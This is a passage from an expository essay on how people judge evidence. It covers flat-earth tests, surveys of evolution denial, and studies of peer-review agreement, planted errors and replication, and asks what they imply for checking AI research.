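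The referees had signed each other's sketches from the level, so they disagreed only about what the sketches meant. Hampden would not look through either telescope and said that he trusted Carpenter. Walsh consulted an optician at Hampden's request, then ruled that Wallace had proved a curvature of "five feet, more or less". Hampden had approved the plan beforehand, and Wallace reminded him in *Letters to John Hampden* that he had said it could not "fail to be thoroughly convincing one way or the other".

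Hampden spent about the next fifteen years calling Wallace a thief and a swindler in letters, postcards and pamphlets. He wrote to Wallace's wife that her husband might come home one day with his head "smashed to pulp". He went to prison for libel more than once. He also got his £500 back, because English law let the loser of a bet reclaim his stake if he asked before the winner received it. Wallace's legal bills came to more than he had won.

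### Rowbotham's lectures

Hampden's belief came from Samuel Rowbotham, by way of Carpenter. Rowbotham lectured under the name "Parallax". As a young man he had lived in a socialist colony beside the same canal and run his own tests there. In *Zetetic Astronomy*, he describes standing in the water with his eye about eight inches above the surface and watching a boat with a five-foot flag travel the whole six miles without disappearing.

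On a round Earth, the horizon from that height is only a mile away, and the water beyond it should hide the bottom 16 or 17 feet of anything six miles off. Ordinary refraction would reduce this to about 13 feet, still far more than the height of the flag. If Rowbotham reported honestly, the likely cause is unusually strong refraction close to the water, where layers of air at different temperatures can bend light along the surface. MacTutor's *Welney, Norfolk* also attributes such sightings to refraction. Wallace avoided most of the problem by observing from 13 feet above the water. The test is easy for someone who knows to put the telescope well above the water, but a sincere beginner could observe from just above the surface and get the wrong answer.

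Rowbotham had a harder time at first with audiences. In Burnley in December 1849, two listeners asked why the hull of a departing ship disappears before its masts. He promised to answer at his next lecture but never turned up, according to *The Founding Father*, a history of the movement's origins. He later argued that the eye loses sight of an object at about 3,000 times its size, so a ten-foot hull vanishes at about six miles and a thirty-foot mast at seventeen. If so, a good telescope should bring the hull back into view. Rowbotham wrote that it does, but elsewhere in the same book he wrote that at sea it often doesn't.

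By the 1850s he had a quick answer to nearly everything. If someone pointed out that ships sail round the world, he replied that they also sail round Britain, and nobody thinks Britain is a sphere. He told persistent questioners to let somebody else speak. Better-educated opponents lost their tempers while he stayed courteous, and he seems to have won over a few people in most towns.

Rowbotham later reprinted dozens of newspaper notices of these lectures. He presumably left out the hostile ones, but the friendly ones show what reviewers thought they could judge. The reviewers praised his clear language, good temper and skill in debate. One paper wrote in 1858 that it was not its place to judge "so important an issue", and another reported in 1862 that mathematicians seemed to attack him holding their weapons by the blade. As Levy's objection to judging experts by debate would lead us to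 expect, a practised speaker beat people who were right but had never had to defend the shape of the Earth in public.

Rowbotham could persuade people even when a test went against him. At Plymouth in 1864, he agreed to observe the Eddystone Lighthouse from the beach, where people could usually see only its lantern. That morning the sea hid half the lantern too, which counts against a flat Earth. But Rowbotham announced that the astronomers' prediction had been wrong, and many townspeople went away impressed.

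An audience in Leeds did better a few years later, as a listener recalled in English Mechanic's *The Disciples of "Parallax"* (1871). Rowbotham had told them that the Astronomer Royal had privately admitted to him that astronomers were stuck in "scientific mud", and that the government's surveyors ignored the Earth's curvature. One listener wrote to the Astronomer Royal and another to the survey office. Both claims were false, and someone read out the replies after the third lecture. A novice who doesn't understand refraction can still check claims like these, about what other people said or did, by writing to them.

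### The Final Experiment

In December 2024 Will Duffy, a pastor from Colorado, took four flat-earthers and four globe-earthers to Antarctica to see whether the Sun stayed up all night. Like Wallace, he tried to get agreement on the test in advance. In Western Standard's *Globe earthers and flat earthers head to Antarctica to settle reality*, Duffy says that the best-known flat-earthers had accepted for years that a 24-hour Sun would prove them wrong. Felton (2025) reports in *What Happened During Flat-Earthers' "Final Experiment" In Antarctica* that Duffy promised to concede if the Sun set.

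The test applies to the usual flat-earth model, which has changed little since Rowbotham. In this model, the North Pole is at the centre of a disc and Antarctica is a wall of ice around the rim. The Sun circles a few thousand miles overhead and lights only the area beneath it, like a spotlight. Night falls when the Sun is too far away.

The group stayed at Union Glacier, 1,138 kilometres from the South Pole according to ScienceAlert. On the flat map, the camp is about 11,700 miles from the centre, and the December Sun circles about 7,800 miles from the centre. At midnight the Sun is on the opposite side of the disc, about 19,500 miles from the camp. London is dark at midnight when the Sun is only about 10,500 miles away, so the same spotlight cannot light a camp nearly twice as far from it. On a tilted globe, the Sun should stay up all night at the camp in late December, about 13 degrees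 above the horizon at midnight and 34 degrees at midday.

The Sun did not set, and the group livestreamed it to more than 4,000 people. Jeran Campanella, who runs a flat-earth YouTube channel, said on camera that he had been wrong about the 24-hour Sun. He later gave up the flat Earth as well, saying it "doesn't work for me", according to ChurchLeaders' *Pastor Takes Flat-Earthers to Antarctica*. Austin Whitsitt, another flat-earth YouTuber, agreed that the Sun had behaved as the other side predicted, but called this "a singular data point" and said he had seen a demonstration that might explain it on a flat Earth. Now I Know's *The Conspiracy That Led to the End of the World* reports that a third participant, Lisbeth Acosta, accepted the midnight Sun but still did not accept that the Earth is a globe. Some believers who had stayed at home suggested that Duffy had filmed everything in a studio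 or a dome, and an Alabama pastor suggested that Satan had lit up the sky with a fireball.

### Saving a belief from the evidence

Whitsitt had a point, though a weak one. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the argument to beliefs in general. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis. A prediction always depends on other assumptions, such as how light travels, whether the instruments work and whether the witnesses are honest. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but we cannot work out which by logic alone, so anyone determined to keep the hypothesis can reject an assumption instead.

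Carpenter rejected the usual way of telling whether points lie on a straight line. Rowbotham replaced the ordinary laws of perspective, and the believers at home stopped believing that everyone on the trip was honest. Hampden's reason for preferring such changes appears in a letter he printed in 1885, in which he wrote that if Wallace's experiment was sound, "then the whole of the Scriptures are false". Someone who sees the choice that way will find it much easier to decide that Wallace was a swindler than to accept his result.

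Scientists also add assumptions to save a theory, sometimes with good results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law of gravity and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that spot. The new assumption made a prediction that could have failed. Whitsitt's demonstration would deserve the same respect if it predicted the Sun's height at Union Glacier hour by hour, as the globe model does. The studio theory makes no such prediction and would fit any footage Duffy brought home.

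The likelihood ratios used earlier for blind followers explain why the footage failed to persuade people at home. If a viewer thinks Duffy would have broadcast a midnight Sun whether or not there was one, the broadcast has a ratio of 1 and should not change the viewer's mind. The people at the camp had little reason to suspect that the Sun was faked in a studio, and all three whose reactions are on record accepted what they saw. But everyone else still had to decide whether to trust those three, as with any other witnesses. Other flat-earthers had begged them not to go and called some of them "shills" (paid agents) before they left, and Campanella expected to be called one again for telling the truth.

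### Where the belief comes from

Few people come to believe on their own that the Earth is flat. Carpenter heard Rowbotham lecture in 1861, and Hampden read Carpenter's book. Campanella and Whitsitt reach their audiences through YouTube. In Hamilton's 2025 survey, respondents who were likely to look up science on social media were about three times as likely to agree with each of six conspiracy claims. Differences in age, education and politics did not explain this, but people who already believe in conspiracies may simply prefer social media.

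Most converts have presumably heard all their lives that the Earth is round, but they change whom they believe. Carpenter is an awkward exception, since he looked through the telescope and drew what he saw accurately, but still misread it. Walsh, a magazine editor with no stake in the outcome, reached the right answer from two conflicting reports and a talk with an optician, so a layperson willing to be persuaded by the evidence could understand it. The survival of flat-earth belief therefore suggests that some people reject good evidence because of its source, more than it suggests that people cannot evaluate a claim when they try.

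A person can also trust scientists on one question and reject them on another. Duffy spent three years arranging a test of the shape of the Earth. *Young-earth creationist takes on flat-earthers* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025) notes that he is also a young-earth creationist, whose church teaches that God made the heavens and the Earth in six literal days.

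## Is evolution denial a failure to evaluate evidence, and what do the two analogies support?

Far more Americans share Duffy's view of creation than believe the Earth is flat, the claim he went to Antarctica to refute. In May 2024, 37% of US adults said that God created human beings in their present form within the last 10,000 years, according to Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism*. Another 34% said that humans evolved with God's guidance, and 24% said that they evolved without it. When Gallup first asked this question, in 1982, 44% chose creation and 9% chose evolution without God, according to its *Evolution, Creationism, Intelligent Design*.

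### How many people reject evolution?

Other pollsters get different figures. In a Pew Research Center survey of 36,908 American adults between July 2023 and March 2024, only 17% said that humans have always existed in their present form (Branch, *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds*). In a 2023 poll by the University of Birmingham and YouGov, 24% of Americans chose creation (Branch, *A multi-country public opinion survey on evolution*). In the newest poll, from July (Research Co., 2026), 39% chose creation, 47% chose evolution and 14% were unsure.

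| Survey of US adults | Creationist statement | Could respondents choose God-guided evolution? | Share choosing creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Co., July 2026 | God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years | No | 39% |
| Gallup, May 2024 | God created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years | Yes | 37% |
| Birmingham and YouGov, 2023, reported by Branch | God created humans and other living things, which have not changed since | Yes | 24% |
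| Pew, 2023–24, reported by Branch | Humans have existed in their present form since the beginning of time | Yes | 17% |

Gallup finds twice as many creationists as Pew, even though its statement is harder to agree with. Anyone who thinks God made humans as they are now a few thousand years ago should also accept Pew's statement, but a person could accept Pew's and reject Gallup's date. One likely reason for the gap is that Gallup's creationist statement credits God, while Pew's doesn't mention God. Pew's middle option also allows for a God who merely permitted evolution. A believer who mainly wants to credit God could therefore choose creation in Gallup's survey and evolution in Pew's without changing her view of the fossil evidence.

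An experiment by Pew Research Center supports this explanation. Pew asked half of its respondents whether humans had evolved, and only those who said yes could then say that God had guided the process. The other half answered a single question that included God-guided evolution as an option. The creationist share was 31% in the first group and 18% in the second. The difference was larger among white evangelical Protestants, at 66% in the first group, according to Hot Air's *How many creationists are there in America?* (2019), and 38% in the second, according to Pew Research Center's *For Darwin Day, 6 facts about the evolution debate*. Pew assigned people to the groups at random, so the second group had no better evidence than the first.

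People also answer differently about humans than about other animals. *No Missing Link* (Weisberg, Landrum and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey experiment in which 52% of respondents rejected evolution when asked about humans, but only 25% did when asked about elephants. Biologists rely on the same kinds of evidence in both cases, so someone who simply found that evidence weak should doubt both. The pattern does not hold for every group. When Pew compared "humans" with "animals" in 2013, white evangelicals were more likely to accept evolution for animals, but white mainline Protestants were more likely to accept it for humans.

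Almost all scientists accept evolution. In 2014 Pew put the same two-option question to the public and to members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, who come from many fields besides biology. NCSE's *Views on evolution among the public and scientists* reports that 98% of the scientists and 65% of the public said that living things had evolved. In a later Pew survey, 76% of Americans said that most biologists accept human evolution, as did 46% of those who rejected evolution themselves. Another 52% of those who rejected it thought that most biologists believe humans have always existed in their present form. So roughly half of those who reject evolution knowingly disagree with biologists. The rest are wrong about what biologists think, which they could find out in a few minutes by Grundmann's procedure of looking up the majority view.

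Acceptance of evolution is unusually low in the United States for a rich country, but it is lower still in some other countries. Across 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, a median of 74% accepted evolution and 21% rejected it, according to Pew Research Center's *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally, but Most Support Gene Editing* (2020). Acceptance ranged from 43% in Malaysia to 88% in Japan, with the United States at 64%, according to Branch's *Acceptance level of evolution in twenty countries*. Acceptance also varies widely with religion within countries. In Canada, for example, 93% of people with no religion accepted evolution, compared with 49% of Christians who said religion was very important to them.

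### Do people reject evolution because they don't understand it?

Weisberg and colleagues tested this with a sample of 1,100 people whom YouGov matched to the US population. They wrote 17 questions, worth 26 points, on inheritance, variation, natural selection and adaptation. Each question asked what scientists think, so a creationist could answer correctly without endorsing evolution. Respondents then said how animals and plants came to exist, choosing among creation by God, evolution that God guided throughout, evolution under natural laws that God set up and left alone, and evolution by natural processes only.

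Creationists scored 11.8 points on average, and people who chose only natural processes scored 15.2. Knowledge still predicted acceptance of evolution after the researchers allowed for religiosity, politics, age, gender and education. But adding the knowledge score to their model only raised a rough measure of how well it fitted the answers from 0.38 to 0.43.

People who accepted evolution without God scored an average of 15.2 out of 26, or 58%, just under the 60% that the researchers treated as a pass. They had planned to require 70%, as Weisberg and colleagues explain in *Erratum*, but lowered the mark on a reviewer's advice. The typical American who accepts evolution without God would therefore fail a basic test on it. Such people are right about evolution, but few of them can have reached that view by evaluating the evidence directly.

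The study can't show whether learning about evolution leads people to accept it or whether people who accept it are more willing to learn about it. Researchers have tried to settle this by teaching evolution in classrooms and measuring acceptance afterwards, with mixed results.

### Does the answer express who people are?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, concludes that people's answers to survey questions about evolution mostly show "who one is, not what one knows". He developed a test of "ordinary science intelligence", which covers basic scientific facts, numerical reasoning and a few puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cognitive reflection and “belief in” evolution*, relatively non-religious people who do better on such measures are more likely to say they believe in evolution, while relatively religious people who do better are less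 likely to.

If he is right, a religious person may know what the theory says but not endorse it. Reason's *Belief in Creationism Doesn't Necessarily Mean You Don't Understand How Science Works* reports that 55% of the 2,000 Americans in his survey marked as true the plain statement that human beings developed from earlier species of animals. The item can't show whether a low score reflects ignorance or disagreement.

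Hodson, Bourne and colleagues (2026), in *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap*, tried to separate knowledge of evolution from acceptance of it at a religious university in the western United States. About half of 769 biology students rated their agreement with five statements about evolution, and the others rated the same statements with "According to science" in front. The average score was 23.2 out of 30 without the phrase and 24.2 with it. So some students were holding back what they knew when the phrase was missing, but the difference was small. In a separate national survey, religious and non-religious Americans differed by about two points on the same statements, and wording might account for part of that gap.

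In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs* (2017), Drummond and Fischhoff used the General Social Survey, a large national survey, to study six issues. They measured education by people's highest degree, the science classes they had taken and their score on general science questions. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, religious and political groups disagreed about evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research, and the disagreement was wider among people with more education or scientific knowledge. The researchers found no such pattern for genetically modified food, which is controversial for other reasons. They suggest that knowledge may help people defend positions they hold on non-scientific grounds. Educated people may also be better informed about which answer their side gives.

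These results are compatible with those of Weisberg and colleagues, who found that knowledge went with acceptance of evolution at every level of religiosity. The association was weaker among more religious people, so the gap between them and less religious people widens with knowledge even though acceptance rises in both groups. In the regression that Weisberg and colleagues report, one more correct answer goes with about 27% higher odds of accepting evolution for someone well below average in religiosity, but only about 9% higher odds for someone equally far above it.

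That still conflicts with Kahan's finding that acceptance falls among the religious. Differences in the questions may explain the conflict. Weisberg and colleagues asked about plants and animals, and offered the option of a God who set up the laws of nature and then left them alone. Among the most religious people with high knowledge scores, 79% chose that option. A survey that offers only "true" or "false" about human ancestry gives the same people no answer they are comfortable with.

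Few people who accept or deny evolution have weighed the evidence, so most denial is not a failed attempt to weigh it. Knowledge has some influence on whether people accept evolution, but religion has more. Religion affects both what people believe and what they are willing to tell a pollster, and surveys can't fully separate these effects.

### Confidence and creationist debates

People who reject a consensus may also overrate their understanding. Light and colleagues, in *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* (2022), compared what people knew about science with what they thought they knew about contested issues, including evolution, vaccines and genetically modified food. The strongest opponents of the scientific consensus tended to know the least and rate their understanding the highest. This finding is about the strongest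 opponents across several issues, so a typical creationist may not be overconfident. But people who think they already understand a subject have little reason to defer to anyone on it.

She may also have heard a good speaker. Duane Gish, a biochemist at the Institute for Creation Research, debated evolutionary scientists hundreds of times from the 1970s onward, and even his opponents admitted that he often won over the audience. He moved quickly from fossils to thermodynamics to the origin of life, while the scientist facing him usually knew one of these subjects well. Eugenie Scott, who led the National Center for Science Education, named this technique the "Gish gallop". Like Rowbotham, Gish had far more practice at debating than most of his opponents.

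It works because a wrong claim takes less time to make than to correct. If a claim takes 20 seconds to state and two minutes to answer, a speaker can make 60 claims in 20 minutes, but an opponent can answer only ten in the same time. A listener who judges the debate by Goldman's test of who leaves fewer objections unanswered will count the other 50 in the creationist's favor.

One of Gish's examples was the bombardier beetle, which sprays attackers with a hot, irritating liquid. He argued that it could not have evolved in stages because the two chemicals it stores would explode as soon as they mixed. Nobody listening in a lecture hall could have tested this, but in 1978 two biologists in San Diego, William Thwaites and Frank Awbrey, mixed the chemicals and found that they did not explode.

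A listener could do better at home by picking five of the 60 claims at random and looking them up. If half the claims were sound, the chance that all five were wrong would be only about 3%, so five failures would be a good reason to distrust the rest. Few listeners will do this. Many in Gish's audiences came from churches that already agreed with him, so his success with them is weak evidence that he changed many minds.

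### Most people accept most of science

Pfänder, Kerzreho and Mercier (2025) found in *Quasi-universal acceptance of basic science in the US* that creationists and flat-earthers don't reject a lot of other science, as they should if they were generally bad at recognizing good science. In four online studies, the researchers asked 782 Americans questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms and whether the continents move. After each answer, they told participants what scientists had concluded and asked whether they accepted it.

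Participants accepted 95.1% of the scientific answers. Those who said they did not trust science at all accepted 87.3%. The roughly 29 people who rated it "completely true" that the Earth is flat and that scientists had covered this up accepted 87.2%. Two of the four studies recruited only people who opposed COVID-19 vaccines, had not received one and doubted that childhood vaccines were safe.

The fourth study is the most revealing because its questions were hard. One asked for the electric charge of the Higgs boson. Participants chose from three answers to each question and got 36% right, barely better than the 33% expected from guessing. When they were then shown the scientific answers, they accepted 91% of them. Each of the ten answers came with two links to sources, and the average participant clicked on 1.36 of the 20 links. Even so, 47% said they mostly agreed with the scientists because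 they had been able to verify the answers independently.

Pfänder and colleagues infer that people reject particular findings that threaten something they care about, and then say they distrust science in general. Two of the three researchers have argued elsewhere that people come to trust science because its findings impress them, and that this trust outlasts their memory of the findings. Someone who hears how astronomers work out what a distant star is made of may soon forget the method but still remember that astronomers seem competent.

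The samples were not representative, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that few people care about. A participant loses nothing by agreeing that the Higgs boson has no charge. The studies also measured only how often people accept correct answers and never presented a false answer labelled as scientific, so the false acceptance rate is unknown. People who clicked on one link in fifteen would probably have accepted many false answers too.

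### The argument by analogy, step by step

The argument from these beliefs to the checking of new research, including research by AI, needs roughly these steps:

1. Many people misjudge settled questions, such as whether the Earth is round and whether humans evolved, although the evidence is overwhelming.
2. New research is harder to judge than settled questions.
3. People who misjudge easy questions will misjudge hard ones at least as often.
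4. So people will often misjudge new research.

Evolution denial supports step 1 much better than flat-earth belief does. Firm flat-earthers are probably 1% or 2% of American adults, while between 17% and 39% choose creation. Evolution is also more like new research in one respect, because a layperson can test the Earth's shape with a telescope and a canal but has to rely on geologists, geneticists and anatomists for common descent.

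But step 1 is about the public, and specialists would do the checking. Only about 2% of scientists misjudge evolution, so the public's error rate can be a very poor guide to that of specialists. This doesn't prove that scientific training improves judgement, because some of the difference between scientists and the public may come from who becomes a scientist. A student who rejects evolution is unlikely to choose a career in biology.

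The evidence on laypeople mostly contradicts step 3's assumption that people go wrong because a question is difficult. Participants in the fourth study did not know the Higgs boson's charge, but nearly all accepted the right answer when they heard it. Americans reject human evolution far more often, even though most of them encountered it at school. They reject the evolution of elephants less often than human evolution, although it is no easier to understand. How often people reject a finding seems to depend more on what it would mean for them than on how hard it is.

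This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because specialists can have motives too. A biologist may have built her career on a theory that a new paper contradicts, and an engineer at an AI company may hope a safety test comes out well because a product launch depends on it. If motives cause many of the errors, we should worry about checkers who want a particular answer, even when the question is fairly easy. We also can't assume better-educated checkers will be unaffected by motives, because education does not close the religious gap over evolution and may widen it.

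Timing is another difference, since even biologists needed years to agree on evolution. Most accepted common descent within about twenty years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, but many doubted until the 1930s that natural selection was the main cause of evolution. We can't infer from their near-unanimity today how well specialists judge a claim in its first month.

The relevance of evolution denial also depends on who makes the decision. In the Research Co. poll, 51% of Americans wanted creationism in their state's school curriculum and 32% did not. But in 1987 the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that required schools to teach "creation science" alongside evolution, and later courts have ruled the same way. Biologists also don't need the public's agreement to do their work. If a small team of specialists decides whether to rely on a piece of AI research, we can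 learn little about the risk from the public's views on evolution. The analogy applies more directly when voters or legislators decide, particularly once the question has become a mark of political or religious loyalty.

Finally, the analogy is about the wrong kind of mistake. Creationists and flat-earthers reject correct scientific findings, but someone who checks AI research will also need to avoid accepting wrong findings that look like good science. The participants who accepted 91% of answers they could not assess, often believing they had verified them, are a closer parallel.

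The two analogies support a more modest conclusion, that a checker's approval is not enough by itself to show that a piece of research is right. People may reject a claim despite strong public evidence, even if they are educated enough to follow that evidence, because they have reasons to prefer another answer. They may also accept a claim out of trust while believing that they checked it. Both can happen to specialists. This does not show how often specialists go wrong. To find that out, someone has to give them work with known errors in it, or follow what happens to the work they approve.

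## How well do specialists judge new work in their own field?

Researchers have tested specialists by planting errors in manuscripts and by repeating published studies to see whether the results recur. They have also sent the same paper to two groups of reviewers and compared the verdicts. This last test is the easiest to run because nobody needs to know which verdict is right, but its results are the hardest to interpret for the same reason.

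### Two committees for one paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014 its two program chairs picked about 10% of submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. Each committee normally had at least three reviewers per paper and an area chair who weighed their reviews. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with five times as many papers, without telling the reviewers, and the rate of disagreement was almost the same (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023).

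| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if the committees had drawn lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |

Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, so about half of the NeurIPS program would have been different with different reviewers. If the committees had chosen papers at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the papers that the other accepted.

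The 2021 chairs then showed area chairs what the other committee had written about the split papers and asked them to comment. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. The area chair stood by the original decision in 45% and thought the other committee was right in only 7%.

In some of the more serious splits, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. The program chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they judged that each had a fatal flaw. In two more cases, both committees knew about the same flaw but disagreed about whether it was fatal.

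The committees agreed even less about which papers were the best. One picked 29 of the 882 for talks or "spotlights" and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Two random lists of those lengths would have about one paper in common.

### Why low agreement need not mean low accuracy

Agreement is low at journals too. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts. Some of the studies used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between manuscripts, as opposed to differences between people rating the same manuscript. It averaged 0.34. Others used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

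κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. It averaged 0.17, compared with about 0.34 for the 2021 NeurIPS committees, perhaps because each committee pooled several opinions.

Kappa depends on the papers as well as on the reviewers, so these low numbers don't necessarily mean that the reviewers judge badly. Two referees might each accept 90% of correct papers and 20% of wrong ones, and err independently. If half of the papers are correct, each referee is right 85% of the time and kappa is about 0.5. If 95% of the papers are correct, each referee is right slightly more often, but kappa falls to 0.2. The referees now accept so many papers that they would agree on 77% of them by chance, and their actual agreement of 81% is barely higher. *Substantial Agreement of Referee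 Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues that kappa has made peer review look worse than it is. By a different version of the measure, referees at a German medical journal agreed substantially about which papers to accept, though not about which to reject.

The intraclass correlation has a similar weakness. If all the manuscripts are about equally good, differences between them can't explain much of the variation in ratings, however careful the reviewers are. This matters for the most negative result on grant reviews, which comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018). The study recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement about the quality of the applications in either the scores or the written critiques. According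 to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer converted weaknesses into scores consistently, but reviewers differed in how they did it.

As that title suggests, the reviewers were trying to separate great proposals from merely good ones. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes a demonstration that measured agreement will often be zero among proposals of such similar quality, even if it is adequate across all the proposals a funder receives. So Pier and colleagues' result doesn't show that reviewers can't recognize a bad proposal, but it is still a problem for a funder that can afford only a few of its good ones.

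Reviewers also disagree because they have to judge whether a paper is new, clear and important as well as correct, and two people can differ about importance without either making a mistake. After adjusting for some reviewers being harsher than others, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in NeurIPS scores came from individual reviewers' personal opinions. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when NeurIPS asked them in 2021 which of their joint papers was better. Lack of expertise doesn't seem to be the main cause. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues studied 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

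If reviewers err independently, their average is more reliable than any one of them. For *k* reviewers whose single ratings have an intraclass correlation of *r*, the average rating has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Bornmann and colleagues put the reliability of a single reviewer's rating at 0.34. At that figure, the average of three reviewers' ratings has a reliability of about 0.61. It takes six reviewers to reach 0.75, which researchers usually call good, and few journals ask that many people to review a paper.

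An editor could get agreement more easily by letting the reviewers talk to each other, but this may not make them more accurate. In an earlier study by Pier's team, which Carnes and Pier (2017) presented to the NIH, reviewers scored applications alone and then discussed them in panels. Agreement, where 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05. The members of each panel had come to agree with one another, but a different panel would have reached a different verdict, so an outsider who saw only one panel's scores would have thought the case much clearer than it was.

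Comparing verdicts can't show how often reviewers are right. For that, we need papers whose faults somebody already knows.

### Planted errors

In the 1990s Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and two colleagues took a paper that the journal was about to publish, put eight errors into it and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. Smith (1997), the journal's editor, describes the result in the editorial *Peer review*. Of the 221 reviewers who replied, 16% found none of the errors, the median number found was two, and nobody found more than five.

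A larger trial ten years later also tested whether training helps. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two. Some were trained after the first paper, face to face or with a self-study package, but the training made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve the detection of errors.

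The error that reviewers found most often was biased randomization. In a randomized trial, chance should decide which patients get the treatment. If doctors can influence the choice, they may give it to healthier patients, who would have done better anyway, and this could undermine the trial's main result. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who were willing to see the paper published.

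These figures may make reviewers look somewhat worse than they are. A reviewer who has found two serious faults can reject the paper and stop reading, and real papers rarely have nine serious faults. Suppose a more realistic paper, with one major error, goes to three reviewers. Each has a 29% chance of finding the error, the average for the first paper in Schroter and colleagues' trial. If their chances are independent, all three will miss it 36% of the time.

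The true figure is probably higher because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose a reviewer has a 70% chance of noticing each of the easiest third of major errors, but only an 8% chance of noticing each of the rest. The average reviewer still finds 29%, but three reviewers would all miss the error in 53% of papers that contain one. Even without conferring, they make the same mistakes because they find the same things difficult. Adding a fourth reviewer would therefore help less than the average suggests.

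### Famous names

An author's reputation may also influence reviewers. *Pandora's Box* describes a test of this by Jürgen Huber and colleagues at the University of Innsbruck. They asked 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, a former student of his with 42. The invitations named only Smith, only Inoua or neither author. When Smith was named, 38.5% of those invited agreed to review the paper, compared with 30.7% when neither was named and 28.5% when Inoua was.

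People who agree to review a paper because of a famous name may already admire that person, which would distort any comparison of their reviews. The team therefore took reviewers who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly gave them a copy that named the laureate, named Inoua or named no author. The copies were otherwise identical, but reviewers rated the one with the laureate's name highest.

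It is reasonable to expect better work from someone with a good track record, and Goldman recommends this to novices. But the editor asks specialists because they can evaluate the paper directly. If all three rely on the author's reputation, they are partly telling her what she already knew from seeing the name. They are then a little like the blind followers described earlier, except that they follow the author instead of one another.

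Journals and conferences can hide authors' names from reviewers. Across 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences, newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of the articles where reviewers could see the names, according to *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* But in the studies that Smith described in 1997, reviewers often worked out who had written the paper even when the names were hidden, and the three largest trials found no improvement in review quality.

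### Do published findings hold up?

Another way to judge reviewers is to repeat the studies they approved. In the early 2010s Brian Nosek and colleagues repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original result 39% of the time, according to The New York Times (2026). In a later project on 50 cancer experiments, fewer than half of the results held up.

The largest project of this kind is SCORE, which the US defence research agency DARPA funded. It involved 865 researchers and drew on 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) report on replications of 164 of these papers. Of these, 49.3% succeeded by the usual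 standard, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Another 9.7% had a significant result with a different pattern.

Small samples can't explain most of these failures. The typical replication was large enough to detect an effect of the original size more than 99% of the time. But the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the typical effect explained 1% of the variation in the outcome instead of about 6%.

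A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the new study may have differed in some way that mattered, such as the country or the decade. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the new data with the original data, which favours the original claim.

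Reviewers had approved all of these papers, but we can't work out their false acceptance rate because nobody has tried to replicate a matching sample of the papers they rejected. The reviewers improved the literature a great deal if only a quarter of the rejected papers would have replicated, but they didn't make it any more replicable if half would have.

Reviewers also lack much of the information they need to judge whether a result is sound. The SCORE researchers could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. They approximately reproduced the published result for 91% of papers when they had both the data and the original code, compared with 38% when they had to rebuild the data from public sources.

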